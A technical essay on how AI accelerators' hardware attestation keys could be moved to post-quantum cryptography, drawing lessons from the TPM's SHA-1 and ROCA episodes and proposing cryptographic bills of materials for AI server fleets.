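*Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a slide deck from Nvidia and Microsoft, marks "IK Fuses" in its H100 diagrams, where IK evidently stands for identity key. For the A100, the Ampere chip before it, the deck marks "EK Fuses". According to the slides, the driver builds the device certificate from the public half of the identity key, which is in rewritable memory on the board. The deck lists a unique identity key pair among Hopper's security features but no separate device secret, though a feature list for a conference audience could easily leave one out.

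Gu and colleagues describe the source of the H100's attestation key as a "fused secret" in one place and as a "hierarchy of cryptographic identities embedded in the silicon" in another. Both descriptions are consistent with a chip that derives the key from a separate secret and with one that uses d in the derivation. If the chip uses d, anyone who computes d can also compute every attestation key the chip will ever have.

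Nvidia encrypts some of the H100's firmware, as it began doing with the Turing and Ampere generations, so the chip must hold at least one symmetric key. But a vendor normally ships the same encrypted image to every chip of a model, so all H100s presumably share the decryption key. A shared key can't replace U, because it can't distinguish one chip from another and extracting it from one chip would expose them all.

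For Blackwell, Nvidia states that the fused private signing key, d, is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. If that is literally true, firmware can't derive anything from d or use it to sign an enrolment request. The attestation key would have to sign the request instead, which is feasible because d certifies that key. Nvidia doesn't say in this statement whether a second secret exists.

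Even a second secret might not be enough, because the hardware could feed it directly into the generator for the elliptic-curve attestation key and never pass the firmware a value from which to make an ML-DSA seed. To find out whether a chip can enrol, a buyer should ask the vendor whether the chip has a per-device secret independent of d, whether firmware receives a value derived from that secret, and whether the code that reads it can be changed.

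The BlueField-3 network card looks more promising. According to Nvidia's documentation, the card follows a Trusted Computing Group draft on device attestation. The DICE requirements forbid using the device secret as an identity value elsewhere, which suggests that the card has a secret separate from its certified identity key. This is an inference from the standard, since Nvidia's page doesn't describe the fuses.

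### An enrolment, step by step

On a Tern with U, the loader can't use the device identity key itself, because the ROM has blocked it by then. The loader does have the elliptic-curve attestation key, together with the certificate in which the device identity key vouches for that key and for the firmware hash. The enrolment could run like this:

1. The vendor's server sends the chip a random number N.
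2. The loader derives P and S. It writes a request that contains N, the serial number, P and a label marking it as an enrolment request.
3. The loader signs the request twice, with the elliptic-curve attestation key and with S, and returns it with its certificates.
4. The server checks the signatures and the certificate chain. It compares Q with the value in its factory records and checks that the firmware hash belongs to a release that generates S inside the chip.
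5. The server adds an entry to a public log.
6. A post-quantum CA signs a certificate for P that names the serial number and the loader's hash.

The second signature in step 3 shows that the chip holds the private half of P and hasn't copied someone else's public key. Checking the factory records exposes chips that were never made, in case somebody has already secretly broken the CA key.

The label prevents a simple fraud. Whoever requests an ordinary attestation report chooses its nonce. An operator could generate an ML-DSA key pair on a laptop, use the hash of the public key as the nonce, and have a genuine chip sign the report. If the vendor accepted that report as proof of enrolment, it would certify a key that the operator can copy. The signed request therefore needs a format in which only the chip's own code can fill in the key.

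The CA can use a conservative algorithm for its own signature in step 6. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend hash-based signatures for CAs. One such scheme, SLH-DSA, doesn't require the signer to track which keys it has used, and its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes. With a signature of that minimum size and an ML-DSA-65 public key of 1,952 bytes, the certificate is about 10 KB. Because the certificate is public, verifiers can fetch it from the vendor's server if the board has no room for it.

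The log guards against backdating. After the break date, an attacker who has computed a chip's old key can sign an enrolment request for a key of his own and date it 2027. Somebody who gained control of the vendor's database, whether an intruder or a government, could insert the matching record. To prevent both, the server hashes each entry,

entry = H(serial number ‖ Q ‖ P ‖ m ‖ date)

and time-stamps the entries every day with a Merkle tree, as a verifier can do with its archive of reports. For a log of four million chips, the proof that one entry belongs to the tree takes 22 hashes, or 1,056 bytes with SHA-384.

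A verifier then sets a cut-off date and accepts only certificates logged before it. If an intelligence service had a working quantum computer before that date, it could have enrolled false keys, and their correctly dated log entries would pass this check. The comparison with the factory records limits the damage to chips that exist. The verifier can limit the damage further by choosing an earlier cut-off, but this excludes chips that enrolled later.

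### Keeping the key through firmware updates

Each new loader has a different hash, so it gets a new key. Before the break date this is only a nuisance, because the chip can use its old elliptic-curve key to enrol again after each update. The Trusted Computing Group expects a change of device identity to require a new certificate.

After the break date, the chip can't enroll new loaders. The old elliptic-curve signature no longer proves anything. The previous loader can't compute the next one's key to sign it, because that requires U, which the ROM has blocked. The owner could start the new loader, note its public key and restart with the old loader to have it signed, but the old loader couldn't distinguish that key from one the owner had made up.

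The vendor can avoid most of this by freezing a small loader and changing only what comes after it. The loader repeats the derivation for the main firmware F:

c₂ = HMAC(c, H(F))

The loader derives the main firmware's key pair from c₂, signs a certificate for it with S, erases c and S, and starts the main firmware. Each update of the main firmware produces a new key pair, which the loader certifies immediately, without the vendor. The Trusted Computing Group calls a certifying component like this an *embedded CA*. The BlueField-3's last two certificates follow a similar pattern.

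A frozen loader has to be nearly free of bugs, because if it leaks c, the vendor has to revoke it on every chip. The *DICE Attestation Architecture* makes this easy by letting a revocation list entry identify firmware instead of a certificate's serial number, so one entry covers every chip that runs that firmware. But after the break date, those chips couldn't get a replacement key over the network. To prepare for this, the vendor could write two independent loaders, have each chip start both once, and enroll both keys before the break date. A leak from one loader wouldn't reveal the other's c, so the vendor could keep the second key in reserve.

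### Chips that miss the deadline

A chip can enrol only if somebody installs the new firmware, starts it and passes messages to the vendor before the cut-off date.

Being offline is the smallest obstacle to enrolment. The messages are a few kilobytes each, so someone can carry them out of an isolated network on a memory stick, provided the vendor accepts an answer that arrives days after the challenge. Spare chips in a warehouse are more of a problem, because nobody switches them on. A resold chip can enrol like any other, because the protocol identifies the chip regardless of who owns it, but its new owner may never hear about the deadline.

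The holder of a smuggled chip has a reason to avoid enrolment, because the request would give the vendor the chip's serial number and probably a network address. Without enrolment, the chip could not attest after the cut-off date, but it would compute as well as before. Its absence from the log would not by itself prove that it was smuggled, because many lawfully owned chips would be missing too.

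The largest group may be chips whose owners never turned attestation on. A company that trains models on its own cluster has little need for confidential computing. According to Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*, confidential computing requires at least Hopper firmware 1.8.0 on the H100 and H200, and the H20 and H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, have their own minimum releases. Servers with older firmware would need one update before they could provide attestation reports and another to add ML-DSA.

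Chips that the vendor hasn't shipped yet are the easiest to enrol. The vendor can run the whole procedure at final testing, when it physically has the chip and can identify it without a signature.

### Vendor-held secrets and site visits

If the vendor kept a copy of each chip's U, it could check the chip without any public-key cryptography. The verifier sends N, the chip answers with its report and

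t = HMAC(c, N ‖ report)

and the verifier forwards everything to the vendor. The vendor looks up U, computes c from U and the hash of the genuine loader, and compares its own t with the chip's. The value takes 48 bytes with SHA-384. Quantum computers barely affect the scheme, and it has no enrolment deadline, so it would also cover the spare in the warehouse and the resold chip, as long as their firmware can compute t.

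In exchange, everybody has to trust the vendor at every check. A verifier can't confirm t independently, and the vendor could produce a correct answer for a chip that was scrapped years ago. A foreign government might not trust a company under another state's jurisdiction to do this. The database would also be an attractive target, because the secrets of four million chips take up only 128 MB and a thief could use them to clone every chip. The vendor could make a regulator less dependent on it by supplying a list of challenges and correct answers for each chip, enough for one check a month over ten years, but that list would also need guarding.

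Nvidia hasn't documented a second per-chip secret for the H100, let alone a stored copy of one, so there is no evidence that it could do this.

The remaining option is to send an inspector, who connects her own equipment to the board, writes the genuine loader into its flash memory, starts the chip and records the public key P that it produces. Her presence replaces the old signature, so this works even after the break date. At ten minutes per chip, 10,000 chips would take ten inspectors about four weeks. If a chip's only secret is d, however, anyone can calculate the key she records, and the visit would prove only that the chip was there that day.

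| Method | What the chip needs | Can it start after the break date? | Whom the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early enrolment | A secret independent of d that only fixed code can read | No | The vendor's check at enrolment, backed by the log |
| Post-quantum certificate for the old key | Nothing new | Yes, if the factory records are intact | The vendor, and nobody having computed d |
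| Shared secret | A secret of which the vendor kept a copy | Yes | The vendor, at every check |
| Physical re-enrolment | A secret independent of d that only fixed code can read | Yes | The inspector |

### Standards for enrolling a chip after sale

Most of the parts for early enrolment exist. The H100 and the BlueField-3 exchange certificates and measurements through SPDM, a protocol from the industry body DMTF. SPDM has messages for requesting a certificate application from a device and for writing a certificate into one of its slots. Its newer versions also support post-quantum signatures. The *DICE Attestation Architecture* defines a certificate extension that carries attestation evidence, and notes that the extension may be useful in enrolment requests under an IETF draft.

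The Trusted Computing Group has also moved its best-known product, a security chip called the Trusted Platform Module, to post-quantum keys. Version 185 of the chip's specification adds ML-DSA attestation keys, according to the group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026).

The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2026), a draft from July, has no certificate type for early enrolment. It requires an *initial* identity key to be bound to the device during manufacturing and certified by the manufacturer. A *local* identity key should be bound to the device after manufacturing and must be certified by a local issuer, such as the owner. A Tern that enrols in a customer's data centre gets its key after manufacturing but its certificate from the manufacturer, so it fits neither definition. The draft doesn't forbid other types of certificate, so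 a vendor could still issue one, but each vendor would have to invent its own format and each verifier would have to support it.

No accelerator maker appears to have published such a procedure. The owner of a BlueField-3 could already have a ministry or an auditor certify keys as local identities, because the card has free slots for customers' certificate chains. If a vendor enrols chips at final testing, their post-quantum keys count as initial identities under the existing rule, even if the chip's design is years old.

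## How the TPM moved from a fixed hash function to replaceable algorithms

The cryptography in millions of chips already sold has weakened before, in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most PCs and servers and in Nvidia's switch trays. Like the Tern, a TPM holds a long-lived identity key, records firmware hashes and signs attestation reports. Early TPMs did all their hashing with SHA-1. Cryptographers published the first serious attack on SHA-1 in 2005, but Windows did not require the replacement chip until 2021.

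### SHA-1 and RSA in every record

A TPM doesn't check firmware. The start-up code sends it a hash of each program before running it, and the TPM adds the hash to one of its *platform configuration registers* (PCRs), of which a PC's chip has 24. Software can't write to a register directly. As Osborn and Challener (2013) describe it, the chip computes

new PCR = H(old PCR ‖ measurement)

The same programs in the same order always give the same final value. According to Osborn and Challener, engineers treat that value as standing for a unique sequence of programs because they assume the hash function is one-to-one. The assumption fails when two different inputs produce the same hash, which is called a collision.

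In TPM 1.2, H was SHA-1, whose output is 20 bytes long. The specification's definitions, reproduced in *TPM 1.2 Structures* (Goldman, 2018), set the same length for register values, nonces, the secret that authorises the use of a key, and the HMAC with which a caller proves knowledge of that secret. A comment in the file reads "algorithm agility is lost due to fixing the hash at 20 bytes". The algorithm's name also appears in commands such as TPM_SHA1Start and TPM_SHA1Update, which are listed in the table of contents of the international standard for TPM 1.2 (ISO/IEC, 2009).

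A longer hash would not have fitted, and the reason was RSA. A TPM has little storage, so it keeps most keys outside the chip, encrypted under a key that never leaves it. Arthur and Challener, in *A Practical Guide to TPM 2.0*, explain that the designers made these records small enough for a single encryption with a 2,048-bit RSA key, which handles 256 bytes at most. That way the chip needed no symmetric cipher, which saved money and avoided trouble with export rules. The record for a stored 2,048-bit RSA key shows how tight the fit was. The last column is a calculation of what SHA-256 would have required:

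| Contents of the record | Bytes with SHA-1 | Bytes with SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of record | 1 | 1 |
| Secret that authorises use of the key | 20 | 32 |
| Secret that authorises moving it to another chip | 20 | 32 |
| Hash of the public part | 20 | 32 |
| One of the key's two primes, with its length | 132 | 132 |
| Total | 193 | 229 |
| Room in the RSA block after padding | 214 | 190 |

The padding also grows with the hash, so a record that had 21 bytes to spare would have been 39 bytes too long. Arthur and Challener write that splitting the record over several RSA operations would have been too slow, and that a longer RSA key would have been an unusual size and made the chip slower and more expensive. Replacing SHA-1 in TPM 1.2 therefore required new record formats, which in turn required new commands and software.

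### SHA-1's decline against the chips in the field

SHA-1 was a good choice when the Trusted Computing Group picked a hash function in the early 2000s. The alternative, MD5, was more widely used but turned out to be weak soon afterwards. In 2005, a new attack on SHA-1 reduced the work of finding a collision from about 2⁸⁰ computations by brute force to 2⁶³, by Arthur and Challener's estimate. The group immediately started work on TPM 2.0, but PC makers were only just beginning to install TPM 1.2.

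| Year | SHA-1 | TPM |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | | Version 1.1b, the first widely deployed one |
| 2005 | First significant attack | Version 1.2 begins to reach most new PCs; work on 2.0 starts |
| 2008 | | Version 1.2 begins to appear in servers |
| 2012 | NIST advises against SHA-1 where collisions matter | |
| 2014 | | Trusted Computing Group publishes version 2.0 |
| 2016 | | Microsoft requires 2.0 in new Windows 10 models |
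| 2017 | First practical collision | |
| 2020 | First practical chosen-prefix collision | |
| 2021 | | Windows 11 requires 2.0 |

In 2017, CWI Amsterdam and Google published a SHA-1 collision, a pair of different PDF files with the same hash. Finding it took about 2⁶³ hash computations, part of which used 110 years of GPU time. Two files made this way share a beginning and differ only in a short stretch of scrambled data, so the attacker has limited control over what they contain.

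A chosen-prefix collision gives him much more. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, define it as starting from any two beginnings, P and P′, and computing M and M′ such that

H(P ‖ M) = H(P′ ‖ M′)

Anything can follow, as long as it is the same in both files. Leurent and Peyrin used this to make two keys for PGP, a system for signing and encrypting e-mail. The keys belonged to different people but had colliding certificates, so a signature certifying one person also certified the other.

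The attack took two months on 900 graphics cards and cost $75,000, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *New SHA-1 Attack*. At lower rental prices it would have cost about $45,000, and an ordinary collision would have cost $11,000. According to Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020), Schneier had estimated in 2012 that an attack would cost $2.77 million, falling to $43,000 by 2021. The ordinary collision cost about a quarter of his 2021 forecast a year early, partly because the mathematics had improved along with the hardware.

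### What a collision does and does not endanger

To use a collision, an attacker has to create both files. If the vendor has already published an honest firmware image, the attacker needs a second file with the same hash as that image, which nobody can produce, even for SHA-1. Measurements of honest firmware from 2008 are therefore still sound.

After the 2005 attack, the Trusted Computing Group reviewed the chip's uses of SHA-1. Its *SHA-1 Uses in TPM v1.2* concluded that nearly all of them were safe, because the chip hashes a fresh random value or a secret together with the data, and because the fixed record formats leave an attacker little to manipulate. The one exception was the command for RSA signatures, where the value added before hashing came from outside the chip. The group calls this inadvertent.

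SHA-1's weaknesses are harder to dismiss for attestation than for key storage. In *TPM and SHA-1*, a cryptography mailing list discussion held a few days after the 2017 collision, Gutmann (2017) pointed out that people mostly use TPMs to store keys, such as those for disk encryption, and that SHA-1's problems don't affect this use. He thought that the 2017 collision affected no version of the TPM, but that a more standard collision attack on attestation was "a bit more complex". Hughes (2017) replied that the attack becomes trivial with collusion, if someone computes a collision and gets one half of it into a product's start-up firmware. Laurie (2017) was less worried because, with the attacks of the time, the approved image would also have had to contain the harmful code, switched off by a few bits, where a reviewer could see it. He called this hard but not impossible, and admitted that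 he didn't know how attestation used SHA-1.

The 2020 attack seems to remove Laurie's obstacle. An insider at a firmware supplier could now proceed like this:

1. He writes a clean beginning P and a beginning P′ with a back door.
2. He computes M and M′ and adds the same remaining firmware to both.
3. The clean image passes review, and verifiers put its SHA-1 hash on their lists.
4. Later he installs the other image on a customer's machine. The TPM's register ends up with the value that the verifiers expect.

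The approved image now contains no harmful code, only some random-looking bytes, which are easy to hide in firmware full of compressed data. A verifier that compares SHA-256 hashes would notice the swap, but one that relies only on a TPM 1.2 would not.

### Identifiers, banks and profiles

TPM 2.0 labels keys, signatures and register values with a two-byte number that identifies the algorithm. Software reads this number first to determine how many bytes follow and how to interpret them. The numbers come from a public list, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Algorithm Registry* (2023). Adding CMAC, which authenticates messages with a block cipher, meant assigning it the number 0x003F. The designers solved the problem of the full RSA block in the usual way, by encrypting the data with a symmetric key and encrypting only that key with RSA. Arthur and Challener report that the group hoped this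 would be the last major TPM specification, and twelve years after its publication there is no TPM 3.0.

The registers come in several *banks*, one for each hash function. *Measured Boot Pitfall PCR Bank Misconfiguration* (raymo200915, 2025) lists four, for SHA-1, SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512, with register lengths of 20, 32, 48 and 64 bytes. When firmware measures a program, it can add the hash to register 0 in every enabled bank. An old verifier can then keep reading the SHA-1 bank while a new one reads the SHA-256 bank, so verifiers don't all have to switch at the same time.

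The chip updates each bank separately, so supporting old and new algorithms side by side is reliable only if the code that uses the chip fills every active bank. The firmware, the boot program and the operating system each have their own method for selecting banks, and mistakes happen. If the firmware fills only the SHA-1 bank when the SHA-256 bank is also on, the SHA-256 registers are still at zero when the operating system starts. Whoever controls the machine can then feed them the hashes of any firmware, and the TPM will sign the result. In 2021 the Google engineer Chris Fenner demonstrated this attack on Microsoft's Surface Pro 3.

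Switching banks also causes a problem for the owner. Microsoft's *PCR banks on TPM 2.0 devices* explains that when Windows ties a key to register values, it ties the key to the hash function too, so the values no longer match after a switch.

The specification describes everything a TPM could do, and a *profile* states what a TPM for a certain type of machine must do. The profile for PCs is the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification*. Dell's comparison lists SHA-256 and the elliptic curve P-256 as absent from TPM 1.2 and present in 2.0, and AES with 256-bit keys as optional in both.

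A specification can assign a number to ML-DSA, but a TPM can use the algorithm only if its maker built it in or added it in a firmware update. Otherwise, the TPM returns an error when it receives that number. Infineon's *SLB 9672 TPM 2.0* (2024), the data sheet of a current chip, lists RSA up to 4,096 bits, three elliptic curves, AES and three hash functions, including SHA-1, but no post-quantum algorithm.

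### How the replacement went

Most of the replacement happened as people bought new computers. Microsoft began requiring TPM 2.0 on new Windows 10 models in July 2016, about seven months before the first practical collision. The industry had by then had eleven years of warning, and every older machine still had its old chip.

Some TPM 1.2 chips could be converted to TPM 2.0. HP, for example, supplied a utility that did this in certain PCs. It worked because the hardware could run either version and the maker had firmware for both. The owner had to clear the chip first, which erased its keys. TPM 1.2 chips without such hardware could not be converted. Windows 11, released in October 2021, required TPM 2.0, but its list of supported processors excluded most PCs old enough to have shipped with TPM 1.2 anyway.

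Software was slower than the chips to move away from a fixed hash function. Sassu (2020), in *ima*, replied to a patch for the Linux kernel's measurement code, which tried to read the SHA-1 bank on the assumption that it was always on. Red Hat's *tpm2* describes a problem with a tool in the company's version 9 system, released in 2022, which still used the SHA-1 bank by default although a TPM no longer has to have one. Nelson's RADIUS requirements treat switching off a compromised algorithm as part of agility, and by that standard the TPM's move away from SHA-1 isn't finished.

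### ROCA, when the keys themselves were bad

In October 2017 researchers led by a group at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed a flaw they called ROCA. It is a better rehearsal for a quantum computer than SHA-1's decline, because it let an attacker compute private keys from public ones. The flaw was in Infineon's code for generating RSA keys, which ran in many of the company's TPMs and smart cards. To save time, the code chose primes of the form

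p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes, or of the first 126 for a 2,048-bit key. Only k and a were random, so p had far less randomness than its length suggests. The structure also shows in the public key, and anyone could tell within a millisecond or so whether a key was affected. The researchers estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take at most 100 years on one processor core. Since the work divides well, a thousand cores could do it in about five weeks.

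Infineon fixed the generator with a firmware update, but the update did not fix existing keys. Owners had to install it, make the TPM generate new keys, and register those keys with every service that had accepted the old ones. Estonia had to replace the keys on about 750,000 national identity cards with Infineon chips, and it suspended their certificates in November 2017. The cards then received new elliptic-curve keys, many of them over the internet.

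The repair was possible because the chips could store new keys, already had elliptic curves built in, and accepted updates under a signature that ROCA had not broken. An H100 can't replace its fused identity key, and it may have no second secret from which to derive a new one.

### Post-quantum TPMs

Version 185 of the TPM specification, published in March 2026, adds ML-KEM as well as ML-DSA attestation keys. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026), ML-KEM is for *endorsement keys*, the TPM's name for its device identity keys. An endorsement key is normally used to decrypt, not to sign. A CA that wants to certify a TPM's attestation key encrypts a secret to the endorsement key, and the TPM reveals the secret only if the attestation key is in the same chip. A forger who computed the private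 endorsement key could decrypt the secret himself and get a certificate for an attestation key on his laptop.

The TPM's designers had planned for new algorithms since 2005, but post-quantum algorithms still required changes to the commands and the interface as well as new identifiers. According to wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview*, version 185 adds three algorithm identifiers and eight commands. wolfSSL's *wolfTPM Post-Quantum Cryptography Release* lists some of the commands, including a pair for ML-KEM encapsulation, in which the algorithm rather than the sender determines the shared secret. Size was also a problem again, because one common interface passes data to the TPM through a window of just under 4 KB, which is too small for an ML-DSA-87 signature. Version 1.07 of the PC profile therefore allows larger transfers.

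wolfSSL sells an implementation of version 185, but in software that runs on another chip, so its protection depends on how that chip starts. For hardware TPMs, the Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026), from August, offers buyers two labels. A "PQC-ready" TPM meets profile 1.07. A "PQC-upgradable" one doesn't yet, but its maker can bring it there with an update in the field, and the update process itself has to be quantum-safe. This is the loader problem from the Tern, now written into a product definition: a TPM that checks updates with an elliptic-curve signature can't earn the second label however much memory it has. The group was still preparing its certification programme in August, so for now a buyer has to rely on the maker's word.

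At least one TPM already has a post-quantum update path. When Infineon launched the SLB 9672 in 2022, it announced that the chip checks its firmware updates with XMSS, a hash-based signature scheme. A TPM can therefore use a post-quantum algorithm to check its maker's updates even if it has none for its owner's keys. The algorithm for checking updates is the right one to build in first, because the maker can then add the others through updates if the chip has room.

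TPM 2.0 also has the secret that early enrolment needs, a random seed. The chip derives its endorsement key from this seed and a template that names the algorithm, so an ML-KEM template would give an ML-KEM key worth certifying.

### What carries over to accelerators

The timing is the least encouraging part. The industry had eleven years of public warning, an active standards group and Microsoft's power to set conditions for the whole PC market, yet it got the new chip into new machines just before the attack became practical, and it fixed few of the old ones. Accelerator makers start with less agreement on formats, and no standards body sets a profile for their chips. But Nvidia designs its chips, writes the driver and runs the verification service, so it wouldn't have to wait for a committee.

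Format limits will probably be a nuisance rather than the main obstacle. The 384-byte signature field in the driver's start-up message resembles the RSA block in TPM 1.2, but one company makes both the driver and the chip, and it has already changed that message once.

SHA-1's decline is a much weaker guide to the damage a quantum attack could cause. SHA-1 weakened publicly as the dollar cost of an attack fell, and even at the end, an attack on attestation needed an insider who had prepared both images in advance. An attacker using Shor's algorithm on a quantum computer needs only a public key, and the first to succeed may keep it secret. Estimates of how long accelerators will remain secure should therefore not assume a decade between the first warning and the first real forgery.

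A TPM costs a few dollars, and in many servers it sits on a small plug-in module that a technician can swap. The H100's identity key is on the same chip as the processor, so an owner who wants a new fused key has to buy a new accelerator.

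## Listing the cryptography in a fleet of AI servers

Firmware updates and early enrolment can help only some of the AI chips in a data centre, and an operator can't tell which ones by looking at the machines. Even two Blackwell chips can check different kinds of signature at start-up. Purchase records list model names and serial numbers, but not curves, fuses or spare secrets. To know which servers will still be able to attest after the break date, an operator needs a list of the cryptography in each one.

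A machine-readable list of the cryptography in a system is called a *cryptographic bill of materials* (CBOM), after the bill of materials, a manufacturer's list of the parts in a product.

### What a CBOM records

The main format for listing cryptography is CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP and the standards body Ecma International. According to OWASP's release history, CycloneDX has covered cryptography since version 1.6, released in April 2024, and the newest version is 1.7, from October 2025. Ecma International adopted version 1.7 on 10 December 2025, according to its *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Specification* (2025).

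A CycloneDX file lists components. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* has four types of cryptographic component: algorithms, certificates, protocols, and related material such as keys and seeds. An algorithm entry can give the family, parameters, curve, functions in use (such as signing or verifying) and quantum security category, where 0 means the algorithm meets none of NIST's categories. A key entry can give the key's size, state and dates, and how it is protected. A certificate entry can also give the issuer and validity period.

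CycloneDX 1.7 introduced standard lists of algorithm families and elliptic curves so that every file uses the same names, according to OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.7 released*. The curve list still has four names for P-384, because it groups curves by the standard that names them (nist/P-384, secg/secp384r1, x963/ansip384r1 and oakley/384-bit Random ECP Group). A search for one name misses files that use the other three unless the software treats all four as the same curve.

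For AI chips, the format's main weakness is that it has no field for whether an element is permanent or can be replaced. The field for an algorithm's environment allows ordinary memory, encrypted memory, a trusted execution environment, hardware, "other" and "unknown". An AES engine fits under hardware, but code in a boot ROM has to go under "other". SPDM, which the chips use for attestation, isn't on the list of protocols, so it also has to be listed as "other".

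CycloneDX lets users add custom properties as name-value pairs. Registering the names publicly is optional, so a chip vendor and a cloud company could use different names to record that a key is stored in fuses, and neither company's software would recognize the property in the other's file.

### Two entries for an H100

The first entry describes the device identity key of one GPU. The names that begin with "fleet" are invented for this example, and the rest follow the standard.

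```json
{
  "type": "cryptographic-asset",
  "name": "H100 device identity key",
  "bom-ref": "rack12-server4-gpu3-identity",
  "properties": [
    { "name": "fleet:storage", "value": "fuses" },
    { "name": "fleet:replaceable", "value": "no" },
    { "name": "fleet:purpose", "value": "certifies attestation key" },
    { "name": "fleet:owner", "value": "Nvidia" },
    { "name": "fleet:location", "value": "rack 12, server 4, GPU 3" },
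    { "name": "fleet:independent-secret", "value": "unknown" }
  ],
  "cryptoProperties": {
    "assetType": "related-crypto-material",
    "relatedCryptoMaterialProperties": {
      "type": "private-key",
      "size": 384,
      "state": "active",
      "securedBy": { "mechanism": "Fuses" },
      "relatedCryptographicAssets": [
        { "type": "algorithm", "ref": "ecdsa-384-bit" },
        { "type": "publicKey", "ref": "rack12-server4-gpu3-public" }
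      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The entry describes the private key without containing it. Two references at the end lead to separate entries for the algorithm and the public key. "Owner" means the party that would have to act if the key needed replacing, which is Nvidia even though someone else owns the GPU.

The second entry covers the signature check that the H100's boot ROM performs on the first firmware it loads. Every H100 with the same ROM can share this entry.

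```json
{
  "type": "cryptographic-asset",
  "name": "H100 boot ROM check of FSP firmware",
  "bom-ref": "h100-rom-check",
  "properties": [
    { "name": "fleet:storage", "value": "ROM" },
    { "name": "fleet:replaceable", "value": "no" },
    { "name": "fleet:purpose", "value": "secure boot" },
    { "name": "fleet:owner", "value": "Nvidia" },
    { "name": "fleet:source", "value": "algorithm undocumented" }
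  ],
  "cryptoProperties": {
    "assetType": "algorithm",
    "algorithmProperties": {
      "primitive": "signature",
      "cryptoFunctions": ["verify"],
      "executionEnvironment": "other"
    }
  }
}
```

This entry leaves out the algorithm family and the quantum category because Nvidia hasn't documented them. A category of 0 would probably be right, but entering it would present a guess as a fact. A program that searches the fleet only for category 0 will find the identity key but miss the ROM check, so the search also has to include entries with no category.

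CycloneDX also records how components relate. According to OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to CBOM*, "provides" means that a component implements an algorithm, whether or not anything uses it, and "dependsOn" marks an actual dependency. An H100 provides attestation even if its owner has never requested a report. If a customer's service depends on those reports, the chip belongs near the top of the list.

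### An eight-GPU server

Take an invented server that resembles common eight-GPU machines. The counts vary between real models, especially for the external roots of trust.

| Part | Number | Permanent element to list | What only the vendor can say | Repair if it is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server processor | 2 | Secret behind the attestation key, in fuses | Whether the code that derives the key can change; what the ROM checks | A new key from the same secret, if that code can change |
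| H100 GPU | 8 | Identity key in fuses, firmware check in ROM | The ROM's algorithm; whether a second secret exists | Early enrolment if one exists, otherwise a new GPU |
| NVLink switch | 4 | Identity key and firmware check | Where the key is; the ROM's algorithm | Early enrolment, or a new board |
| ConnectX-7 network card | 8 | Identity key and firmware check | The same | Early enrolment, or a new card |
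| BlueField-3 | 1 | Key behind the L4 certificate | Whether it comes from a separate fused secret | Early enrolment, or a new card |
| Management controller | 1 | Firmware key or its hash, in fuses | Whether the server maker switched secure boot on | Probably a new board |
| External root of trust | 8 | P-384 firmware check in ROM | Whether spare key slots are free | A new board |
| TPM | 1 | Random seed; check on updates | Which algorithm checks updates | Firmware update, or a new plug-in module |
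| SSD | 10 | Firmware check | The algorithm and where its key is | A new drive |

The *management controller* is a small computer on the main board that lets administrators run the server remotely, even when the server's processors are off. It is easy to forget because it never appears in the operating system's list of devices, but it can install firmware on many of the other parts.

That makes 43 chips. The ten SSDs are the largest group but matter least for attestation, because remote verifiers seldom check a drive's identity and the owner can replace a drive in minutes. An outsider's trust in the server depends on the GPUs and the processors, so the most important missing entries are in their rows.

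A thousand such servers contain 43,000 chips but only nine chip models. The vendor or the operator can therefore describe each model once, and the file for each server can point to those descriptions. CycloneDX supports this with BOM-Link, which gives every component in every file a unique address. Only the details that differ from chip to chip, mainly the public keys, need their own entries. If everything in the table except the SSDs, the management controller and the external roots of trust has its own key, the thousand servers have 24,000 public keys, which take up a few megabytes.

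### Where the data comes from

Certificates are the best source of information about identity keys. A program on the host or the management controller requests each chip's certificate chain over SPDM and reads the curve, signature algorithm, serial number and expiry date from every certificate. A fresh challenge then confirms that the chip has the matching private key. The operator has to keep the certificates themselves, because Nvidia's verification results omit the algorithm and the curve.

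A certificate doesn't show where the private key is stored, whether the chip has a second secret, or how the ROM checks firmware. Chips that don't support SPDM don't respond to its certificate requests.

**Firmware images** fill part of that gap. The lengths of an image's signature and public key often identify the signature scheme, as they did for the Blackwell firmware in Nvidia's driver. A scanner can also search the code for constants that an algorithm needs. ML-DSA, for example, does its arithmetic modulo 8,380,417, so an image that contains this number may well contain ML-DSA. Neither method works on the encrypted parts of an image, and finding an algorithm's constants doesn't prove that the chip ever runs it.

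Firmware images never include the ROM's own code, but the first image the ROM loads has to carry the signature that the ROM checks. An operator who can read that image from the board's flash memory and work out its format could identify the ROM's signature scheme. This takes an engineer some effort, but only once per model. This method would not reveal unused features of the ROM, such as a dormant post-quantum check.

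**Network scans** connect to every address in the data centre and record the certificates and algorithms that each service offers. They are good at finding forgotten web interfaces on management controllers. But they detect almost nothing in the table above, because chips start up inside the machine and SPDM messages usually travel over the server's internal connections. They also miss spare servers that are switched off.

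Vendor declarations are usually the only source of information about a chip's ROM code and fuse map. One page per chip model would be enough to list the algorithms in the ROM, the number of key slots, the fuses still writable after sale, and whether the chip has a secret independent of its identity key. It is unclear whether any accelerator maker has published a cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM) for its chips. Nvidia's Device Identity Services offers root certificates, public keys and certificate policies, but these mostly cover the upper, replaceable part of the certificate chain.

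An operator can't easily check a vendor's declarations about its ROM, although a laboratory that signs a confidentiality agreement could compare them with the source code. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX helps a little, because its *citations* record who supplied each piece of data. A reader can then see whether the operator read a curve from a certificate or got it from a salesman's e-mail. The file can also mark a component's list as incomplete, so that nobody takes a missing ROM entry to mean that the ROM contains no cryptography.

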